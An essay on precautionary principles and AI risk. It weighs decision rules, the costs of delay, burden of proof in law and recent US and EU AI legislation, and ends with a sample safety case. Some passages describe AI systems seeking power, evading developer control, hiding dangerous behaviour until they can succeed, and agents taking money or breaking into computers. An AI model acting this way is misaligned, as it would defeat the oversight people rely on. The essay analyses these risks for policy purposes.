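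Regulators of toxic chemicals routinely act without proof. They take a dose that seems acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100, to get a limit for humans. They can do this without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes such margins as precautionary defaults, assumptions that regulators act on until they have better information.

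Some versions of the precautionary principle concern what to believe. One, based on an idea that arguably goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that this would distort people's picture of the world in the long run. It also leads people to count the stakes twice, first by raising the probability of an AI takeover because a takeover would be terrible, and then by multiplying that probability by how terrible it would be.

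### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain protective measure, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *r* be the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* its cost, in the same units as *L*. On average the measure prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if this is greater than *C*. In other words, people should act if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

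Suppose *L* is 100 and the measure halves the risk. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking when *p*, the probability of catastrophe without it, is above 2 percent. If it costs 10, the threshold is 20 percent. If it costs more than 50, it is not worth taking even when the catastrophe is otherwise certain. Doubling *L* halves both probability thresholds but does not change *p*.

Saying that human extinction would be terrible argues only for a large *L*. An advocate of precaution must also give evidence that the proposed measure would reduce the risk, and some estimate of what it would cost. Opponents can't answer the case just by saying that nobody has proved the danger, because the rule doesn't require proof. They have to argue that the probability is below the threshold, that the measure wouldn't work, or that it costs too much.

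If 100 stands for the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, a cost of 1 is as bad as 80 million deaths. The 2 percent threshold in the example therefore applies to a drastic measure. Most government and company spending on safety research is tiny on this scale, so a much lower probability can justify it.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments and campaigners usually state the precautionary principle in words rather than as a formula. The Rio Declaration of 1992, agreed at a United Nations conference, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This weak form of the principle removes an excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what to do. Because the measures must be cost-effective, both *C* and *r* still count, so anyone who accepts the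 threshold rule can accept this form too.

The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stronger. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. They also called for an open, democratic process that considers alternatives, including not going ahead.

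According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strong form of the precautionary principle requires the proponent to show safety only up to some threshold. The encyclopedia rejects the reading, common among critics, that the principle requires proof of absolute safety and would therefore halt all progress. The Wingspread statement doesn't set the threshold.

Placing the burden on the proponent gives a company a reason to investigate its product, because it must show the product is safe before selling it. If the company could sell the product until somebody proved it harmful, it would have a reason not to look too closely. Arcuri, whom the encyclopedia cites for this point, discusses sharing the burden, so that those who want to regulate offer some evidence that serious harm is possible and the proponent supplies information about the activity. This division suits AI fairly well,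 because outsiders can describe a danger but only the developer has full access to the model and its training.

### Principles made for catastrophes

Several philosophers have tried to say when precaution should override an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule that selects the option with the best worst case. As a general rule it is absurdly cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

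- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any security.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks that the argument over climate change is mostly about whether such conditions hold, and the same seems true of AI. Barnett and colleagues, who compared fears of a hidden plot to fears of poisoned cookies, would deny that the threat is credible. Someone with a disease that AI might help cure would not agree that they care little about the gains. People worried about AI therefore still need evidence about power-seeking to use Gardiner's principle, because its fourth condition is that the threat is credible.

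His conditions also presuppose a precaution that works. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a value of −100, that delaying development costs 10, and that the delay may or may not prevent the catastrophe:

| | AI is dangerous and delay prevents disaster | AI is dangerous and delay fails | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −10 | −110 | −10 |
| Go ahead | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The worst result of delaying is −110 and the worst result of going ahead is −100, so going ahead is the maximin choice. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, favors delaying. It compares each result with the best one in the same column, and by that measure delaying can leave someone at most 10 worse off than they might have been, compared with 90 for going ahead. Gardiner's restricted principle does not apply here, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

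Sven Ove Hansson found the same conflict in the example of adding iron acetate to a dying lake. The chemical might save the lake or do nothing for it, and would harm animals that drink there either way. He considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, whereas Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Two people who agree on all the numbers can therefore mean opposite things by "be cautious".

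The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is best known as a critic of the precautionary principle, but he has also defended special precautions against catastrophes whose probability regulators can't reliably estimate. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he concedes that even a low risk may justify regulation as a kind of insurance. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He would still take the cost of the regulation into account.

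Daniel Steel's account of the precautionary principle lets the standard of evidence vary. Its basic rule is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Each specific version of the principle names a harm, the level of knowledge required to act, and a precaution. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same version does not also recommend against it, and people should choose the cheapest consistent precaution. Steel would set the required level of knowledge as low as it can be while the principle still gives consistent advice.

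For AI, a standard that required only that a harm be possible would be too low. It is possible that advanced AI will disempower humanity, and that without advanced AI humanity will fail to stop an engineered plague. A principle that called for action against both threats would recommend both banning AI and not banning it. If the standard were higher, such as a described mechanism with some experimental support, only one of the two threats might meet it, and which one would depend on the evidence.

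### Three applications to AI

Price's slogan for how stakes affect risk assessment is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm.

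On this basis Price holds that the case for setting aside worries about AI has to be far stronger than the case for raising them. This seems sound as advice about what to investigate, but the evidence needed to take a risk seriously differs from the evidence needed to justify a particular response. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Nobody could currently show that a new and powerful system meets that limit, because the possibility of a flaw in the safety argument would by itself add more risk than the limit allows. In practice the limit would work as a ban, and a defence of a ban has to take account of its downsides.

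In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 percent chance of it within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that a 1 percent chance of such a technology within a decade is a credible near-term risk that warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. He doesn't specify the measures, because he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

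Chappell's 1 percent is the chance that the technology arrives. The chance of catastrophe is that figure multiplied by the chance that the technology would be catastrophic. If the second chance is 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. With *L* at 100, a measure that halves this risk is worth taking if it costs less than 0.05. On the scale of lives, that limit is still equivalent to 4 million deaths, so Chappell's modest premise supports a good deal of research.

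One commenter on Chappell's essay disputes both *p* and *r*. The commenter puts the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far less than 1 percent, and argues that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell replies that this decade isn't typical, because progress has been surprising and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He says he doesn't know enough to comment on whether the research would be useful. This leaves a gap in the argument for funding it, since a high probability of disaster doesn't justify spending on something that won't help. There is now some evidence that research can help. In the office-task experiments, a simple reminder of the rules made the Gemini models take far fewer shortcuts, but we don't know whether such fixes would restrain a far more capable system.

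In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) takes the strong form of precaution to its limit. He places the burden of proof on developers, as with any other product, and wants them to show that their AI will be safe however capable it is, however it is used, and whatever it learns later. He admits that this is a very high standard, since nobody can show that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, and he expects the task to be harder with a much more capable agent. He thinks the most we can hope to show is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour.

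If no developer could ever meet the standard, Yampolskiy's burden of proof amounts to a prohibition. A prohibition may be right, but his comparison with other products doesn't support it, because manufacturers of cars and medicines only have to show that the remaining danger is acceptable for a stated use, not that nothing can go wrong.

### When precaution forbids both choices

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong principle gives no guidance, because regulation carries dangers too. A rule against a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, applies this objection to AI, arguing that restrictions might prevent disasters but would also hold back benefits such as faster vaccine development. If a threat of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both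 releasing AI and restricting it.

Sunstein suspects that people overlook this for psychological reasons. They dislike losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and forget the harm of going without it. Many also assume that natural things are harmless, even though some, such as tobacco, are not.

The objection works against a principle that reacts to every conceivable harm. It has less force against Steel's version, which requires consistency, and none against the threshold rule, which counts harms on both sides. Those harms also may not be equal. People die when a vaccine is postponed, but others can still develop it later, whereas no one can reverse an extinction.

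Ethics Unwrapped concludes that the precautionary principle probably gives little help with AI, partly because experts disagree so strongly that the evidence may not be enough to trigger it. But the Rio Declaration was a response to that kind of disagreement, and if disagreement were enough to rule out the principle, it would never apply where people wanted it. A better objection is that the principle doesn't specify how credible a threat has to be.

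Combining precaution with ordinary cost-benefit reasoning raises another difficulty. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses the principle as a "partial decision-rule", which applies only in certain situations, particularly those of scientific uncertainty. Such a rule has to specify where it stops applying. Suppose precaution governs AI while experts can't agree on a probability, and they then settle on 3 percent. A restriction that the principle had required might now fail a cost-benefit test, although nobody has discovered that AI is any safer. The threshold rule avoids this problem by using rough probabilities throughout, but this requires treating guesses as numbers.

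### What delay costs

Forgone benefits are the most serious drawback of slowing AI down, and for some people they could be decisive. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of those alive. If superintelligence would quickly end death from disease and old age, each year of delay would mean that 0.75 percent of the present population dies who could have been saved. If we count only people now alive and treat each death equally, a one-year delay is worth it only if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

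Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines this trade-off. It leaves future generations out of the analysis and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Under many of his assumptions, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. Many of his models favour moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so he doesn't conclude that developers should simply race.

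The surgery comparison is fair to people who are dying now, and it corrects a habit of treating delay as harmless. But it depends on several assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, or would take decades to do so, a year's delay does far less harm. If people who haven't been born yet also count, extinction is a much greater loss than 8 billion deaths. And a patient normally consents to surgery, whereas a company that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk without their consent.

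Delay can also have value beyond the safety it directly provides, because people may learn something while they wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and uncertainty may shrink later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Suppose a system is worth 20 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is better than never building it. Now suppose that waiting a year subtracts 1 from the value but reveals whether the system is dangerous. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17, because the system is released only if it is safe.

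- If a year of testing would reveal every dangerous system, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17.
- If testing would catch half of the dangerous systems, waiting is worth 18 − 5 − 1 = 12.
- If nobody would learn anything, waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7, and immediate release is better.

Our poor understanding of AI systems is a good reason to wait only if somebody is likely to understand them better afterwards, so an advocate of delay has to say what researchers would do with the time. The risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason to act quickly. Greenhouse gases, for example, accumulate while governments hesitate, and a pause in one country might allow a less careful AI developer elsewhere to take a lead that nobody can reverse.

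The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle, that takes forgone benefits into account. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. In its favour, technology has cured diseases and made most people much richer, and the victims of excessive caution are hard to see, since nobody can name the patients who would have been saved by a drug that was never developed.

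Steel gives historical evidence for the other side. In past decisions about threats such as industrial pollutants, he finds a pattern of long delays that led to serious and lasting harm. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he finds that authorities often imposed no regulation, or only mild and reversible rules, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He thinks this pattern arises because an influential party profits now, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people who are far away or not yet born.

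That cause seems to be present in AI, where companies earn money from releases and the public would share the harm from any disaster. But Steel's cases show how institutions tend to err about pollutants and products. They are a reason to distrust More's default as a general policy, but they aren't evidence about the goals of trained systems. The reverse default isn't self-evident either, and a defender of either default has to argue that its errors would do less harm.

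### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold *C* / (*r* × *L*) falls towards zero as *L* grows. Yampolskiy uses this reasoning against people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible. He writes that if even the tiniest probability is multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, the mathematics seems to be against scepticism.

This argument proves too much, because with an infinite *L*, any measure that has any chance of helping is worth any finite cost. The same reasoning supports building superintelligence as fast as possible, in case only superintelligence could save humanity from an asteroid. With infinite stakes on both sides, the calculation gives no answer. Martin Peterson proposes a rule with a similar weakness. It excludes every act with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome, and if we take "non-zero" literally, that may be every act.

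The usual arguments for precaution about AI don't depend on such numbers. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an earlier essay, Chappell suggests that some spending on global catastrophic risks is worthwhile unless you can show that the chance of disaster is below something like one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, so a research programme that cut that risk by 1 percent would save 80 expected lives. If a life is worth $1 million, well below the figure American agencies use, society should be willing to pay up to $80 million for the programme. That sum would fund a few research groups, but it is far too small to justify halting the industry.

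People who want to justify more usually appeal to the future. If humanity could last for millions of years, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the deaths of everyone now alive. Thorstad disputes this inference in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that across a range of assumptions, believing in high existential risk makes reducing that risk much less valuable. For example, if every later century carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries if it survives this one. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it can expect about 999. So the more dangerous someone thinks later centuries will be, the less future they can expect to protect from AI.

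Someone who argues from astronomical stakes can reply that AI is an unusual danger, and that humanity would be much safer once it had passed. This may be true, but it is an extra claim about distant centuries, and nobody has strong evidence for it. It seems wiser to base the case for precaution on the lives of people alive now and their near descendants. The loss is then still large enough to matter at a probability of 1 percent, but not so large that the other numbers in the calculation stop mattering.

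### Fifty small risks

A regulator might accept every release of a new AI system because each is nearly harmless, and so accept a serious risk without ever deciding to. Suppose the regulator intervenes when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 percent. Developers release fifty systems, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. No release comes near the limit. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

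1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent.

A precautionary principle leaves open whether a decision-maker should consider each AI release separately or all of them together. Each release on its own brings clear benefits and very little danger, so caution may not even be permissible, but the releases taken together may call for a ban. Johanna Thoma analysed this difficulty for precautionary principles in general in *Time for caution* (2022), and Vredenburgh applies the analysis to AI. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each decision separately, as they have with climate change, and doubts that reflection on the principle will lead anyone to ban powerful AI.

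The obvious fix is to limit the total risk from the whole series of releases. Thoma argues that precautionary principles have to constrain decisions over time, but that this creates new problems. A total limit of 1 percent would allow ten releases that each carry a 0.1 percent risk. Before the eleventh, its developer can truthfully point out that the first ten dangers have passed and that this release is no riskier than the first was. This will persuade a regulator who ignores past risks. The limit is also likely to be vague, so no single release will seem to cross it.

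The threshold rule handles the example better than a fixed trigger does. With *L* at 100, a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe has an expected loss of 0.1. If a release brings benefits worth 0.05, the developer should hold it back, even though the risk is a tenth of the regulator's limit. If it brings benefits worth 0.2, the release is worth the risk. The rule gives the same answer for all fifty releases together, which in the second case bring benefits of 10 against an expected loss of 4.9.

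This works only if the risks add up in a simple way. They don't if AI slowly weakens connected institutions, as Vredenburgh fears it might. In that case, the fiftieth system would be more dangerous than the first because forty-nine others are already in place, and nobody would notice this by studying the fiftieth alone. Central banks faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis and began to test how portfolios would withstand sudden shocks. Vredenburgh would like comparable ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

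Vredenburgh raises a moral objection to relying on an accident to frighten governments into a ban, which some people expect to happen. A regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules weak, hoping that an accident will create support for a ban, uses the victims as a mere means. The plan is also risky, because the accident would have to be bad enough to change minds and still leave people able to respond.

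### Research, monitoring, delay and prohibition

Some precautions cost many thousands of times more than others, so a single standard of proof for all of them makes little sense. Alan Randall says that a remedy's potency should depend on how strong the evidence is and how serious the threat is, and that a remedy needs less evidence to justify it if it will also produce new evidence.

The table applies the threshold rule to a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. The costs, death tolls and shares of risk removed are invented for illustration, with a life valued at $1 million. The death tolls for delay and prohibition are the numbers of people who would die waiting for AI that could have saved them.

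| Measure | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research costing $10 billion | 10,000 | 1% | about 0.01% |
| Monitoring costing $100 billion | 100,000 | 5% | about 0.03% |
| One-year delay, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 10% | 0.75% |
| One-year delay, if AI would prevent all deaths | 60 million | 10% | 7.5% |
| Fifty-year ban, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 300 million | 75% | 5% |
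| Fifty-year ban, if AI would prevent all deaths | 3 billion | 75% | 50% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent should support the research and the monitoring but oppose both delay and prohibition. At 10 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile even for someone with very high hopes for AI, while whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how high those hopes are. A sceptic and a pessimist whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred may therefore still agree on the first two rows, though they are unlikely to find this out if they argue about "precaution" in general.

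Estimates of *r* deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they depend on what kind of danger one expects. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, with 1 point from AI systems that would show early signs of power-seeking and 11 from the patient systems described earlier, which would not. Monitoring that prevents half of the first group's catastrophes and 2 percent of the second's removes 0.72 points, only 6 percent of the risk. Someone who thinks patient systems are the main danger can't use the full 12 percent to argue for monitoring and then assume that monitoring will catch those systems. Monitoring would probably still be worth its modest cost, and as Randall's scheme suggests, what it finds could change the estimates for everything else.

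For prohibition, *r* could even be negative, because a ban that careful developers obey and reckless ones evade might raise the risk. Its supporters therefore have to show that they can enforce it. They also have to compare it with both inaction and milder measures. In the last row of the table, a ban beats inaction above 50 percent. Compared with a one-year delay, the ban costs an extra 2.94 billion lives and removes an extra 65 percent of the risk, which raises the threshold to about 57 percent.

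However, a legislature could stop development for one year and then decide whether to renew the halt, rather than commit to fifty years at the start. At each renewal, supporters would have to explain what people had learned in the past year and how much another year would reduce the risk, and opponents would have to show what people were losing by waiting.

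## Who must prove what in law and company policy

At each such renewal, developers would know far more about their models than legislators would. They have the models, the training records and the logs of every test, and they choose how much of this to show others. Some lawyers think this is reason enough to put the burden of proof on developers. The argument doesn't depend on how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can agree that the people able to examine a system should report on it.

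### The side that has the information

A dispute over nuclear testing produced one of the clearest statements of this argument. In 1995, as France was resuming underground tests in the South Pacific, New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French atmospheric tests. The International Court of Justice refused by 12 votes to 3, because only new atmospheric tests would have affected the basis of its 1974 judgment.

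In his dissent from this order of the International Court of Justice (1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out that France had all the information about the danger and New Zealand had only indirect evidence. New Zealand complained that France had allowed just three limited investigations of Mururoa atoll and none of Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger explosions. One team thought radioactive water might leak out within 1,000 years, and another, led by Jacques Cousteau, thought it might happen in 100 to 300 years. France replied that its tests were safe and that New Zealand was imagining disasters of "Hollywoodian proportions".

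Weeramantry saw two ways to handle this. The court could ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the other side doesn't rebut it. Or it could presume that the tests were dangerous until France proved them safe. He thought international law gave the court enough support to reverse the burden in this way, but he applied the ordinary burden and found that New Zealand had met it. This makes his conclusion stronger, because it doesn't depend on the more contested rule.

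New Zealand had also offered to settle for less than proof of safety. It would have accepted a ruling that France must not test before carrying out an environmental impact assessment. If the tests were as safe as France claimed, the assessment would have confirmed it and ended the case.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They also find it logical to transfer the burden of proof to developers, who should fully understand a product's dangers before selling it. But they concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. Some treaties do reverse it for particular activities. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, France and the United Kingdom could keep the option of dumping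 certain radioactive waste at sea only if they reported studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life.

International courts have declined to turn such provisions into a general rule. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice (2010) accepted that precaution could be relevant but did not reverse the burden. A World Trade Organization panel required the European Communities to justify their ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body overruled the panel on this point, holding that the United States and Canada first had to make a prima facie case against the ban. As Druzin and colleagues note, the Appellate Body also held that the precautionary principle does not by itself excuse a panel from interpreting the treaty in the normal way.

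The beef ruling may be more useful to advocates of AI regulation than it looks. The burden of proof ordinarily falls on the complainant, and in that case the complainants were exporters who wanted a restriction lifted. A government that restricted imported AI systems would start with the same advantage, though not a large one. The Europeans had it and still lost because they had not based their ban on a proper risk assessment.

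The argument from access to information supports requiring developers to investigate and disclose more strongly than it supports requiring them to prove safety. France could have drilled into the atoll and measured what it found. An AI developer can run any test it likes, but it has no reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights, so it may know little more than outsiders do about whether the model will seek power. A developer that has investigated thoroughly and found nothing has met the duty that this argument supports, even though it still can't show that the model will never seek power.

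The argument also weakens as other people gain access, because independent evaluators who can see whatever employees see can do some of the proving themselves. Even Weeramantry, when he applied the ordinary burden, first required a prima facie case, which he said a court should not find lightly. The incidents of 2026 probably supply a prima facie case that AI agents will break into other people's computers, but not that they will disempower humanity.

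### What California wanted to see

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have put much of the burden on developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law and requires much less than proof. But the bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

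According to a legislative analysis that Druzin and colleagues quote, the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that it would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

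Newsom thereby placed a burden of proof on the legislators. They could only have met it with trends, theory and results from weaker systems, because nobody can observe a model that doesn't exist. Asking for trends is reasonable, but he didn't say what kind of trend would have been enough.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law sets no limit on how risky a model can be. A developer breaks it by failing to publish, misleading the public or ignoring its own framework,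 and can release a dangerous model while complying with it. The law is close to what the argument from access to information supports, since it gives the public more information and leaves the default in place.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, changed in a similar way before it became law. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

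Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further in one respect. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. The audits are the law's main addition because California largely has to rely on companies' own accounts of what they have done. All three states base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An auditor who checks compliance can discover that a company broke its promises, but a company that promised little and did what it promised would presumably pass.

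The content of those promises therefore matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that legislators increasingly use companies' frameworks to hold them to account. It rates the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Legislators could turn such criteria into minimum requirements, so that developers no longer wrote the standard for judging their own conduct.

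### Europe's presumption

The European Union's AI Act places a burden of proof, in the strict sense, on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless the argument convinces the Commission.

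A developer that loses that argument can still put the model on the market, but it must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice accept further duties. They must consider loss of control among other risks, go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify the choice to someone outside the company.

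Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or recalled. But it can demand new safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so part of the burden of proof returns to the regulator when it wants to intervene.

### Proposals as of December 2026

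The United States still has no federal law of this kind. Tam describes a largely voluntary federal approach, alongside several bipartisan bills that would require audits or evaluations before release. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. That may lead to such a law, though the White House may resist.

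California may move sooner. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, dates the state's new recommendations to November 18. The recommendations would let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, place every major developer under continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and require off switches that a company's own AI systems can't disable. The state could also limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the recommendations and would go further in places. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7. Newsom now favours stronger powers than those he vetoed in 2024. The incidents of the past year may have given him the evidence he wanted, though public opinion had also turned against AI companies by then.

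Anthropic has made several proposals that assign the burden differently. In one essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants regulators to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Under that rule, a developer could not sell a model without showing that it meets the standard. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would likewise require developers to show how they have reduced certain catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

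Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, and be capable of killing or badly hurting over 50 people or costing more than $1 billion. If the evidence were unclear, the judge would leave the model in use, a benefit of the doubt that an aircraft maker does not get.

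The draft would work best against dangers that appear early. Outside evaluators would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours, and they might find many to report in a reckless model. But if a system behaved well until it had a real chance of success, like the kind described earlier, the government would have almost no evidence to present to a judge.

Amodei's latest proposals are closer to the airplane model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the fifth principle would allow a halt to training or use when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds and its safeguards have not kept pace. Developers would also have to assess the risks of training a model and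 using it internally, which matters for power-seeking because a system could escape before it went on sale. They would remain liable in tort even if they followed every rule, though an injured person who sued would normally have to prove the case.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its many signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The proposal puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and the standard is very high, since a sizeable minority of doubtful scientists could keep the ban in place. Scientists would also have to reach their consensus by studying weaker systems, and those results may not carry over to superintelligence.

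A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further still and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would stay in place regardless of the evidence unless Congress repealed it.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer of a very large model, that it poses no systemic risk | European Commission | Substantiated arguments | Duties to test, reduce risks and report |
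| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, that it has guarded against critical harm | Attorney general and courts | Reasonable care | Legal action; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | The developer, that it has published a framework and followed it | The public and the state | Mostly the developer's own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and the state | Mostly the developer's own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
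| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, that a model is dangerous | A federal judge | Foreseeable, near-term risk of grave harm | The model stays in use |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Those who want to build, that it will be safe | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong public support | The prohibition continues |

### A safety case in miniature

Where a developer does have to show that a system is safe enough, it needs some way of setting out its reasons. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An invented example for an agent that manages office budgets might look like this:

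- Claim: in ordinary office use, the agent will take money or access without approval in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- Argument: the agent rarely tries to do this, and when it does, a payment system that it can't alter stops it.
- Evidence: the agent made no such attempt in 168 test tasks, and the payment system stopped 99 of 100 attempts by human testers.
- Gap: the tests were few, and the agent may behave differently when it has found a way past the payment system.

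The numbers don't quite support the claim. As in the office-task experiments, a clean record in 168 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent. If 1 percent of attempts get past the payment system, the combined rate could be as high as 1.8 in 10,000. With about 300 clean tests, that upper limit would fall to 1 in 10,000.

That repair works only if the two safeguards fail independently. An agent with enough strategic awareness might leave the payment system alone until it found a flaw, and then succeed on every attempt. Multiplying the two rates would then badly understate the danger, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. A reviewer can spot this problem because the assumption of independence is explicit in the safety case.

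*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument a developer might offer, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. The budget example relies mainly on control. Arguments from inability are the easiest to support today, but they stop holding as systems improve, and the developer then needs good evidence about what the system would choose to do.

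### What companies promise

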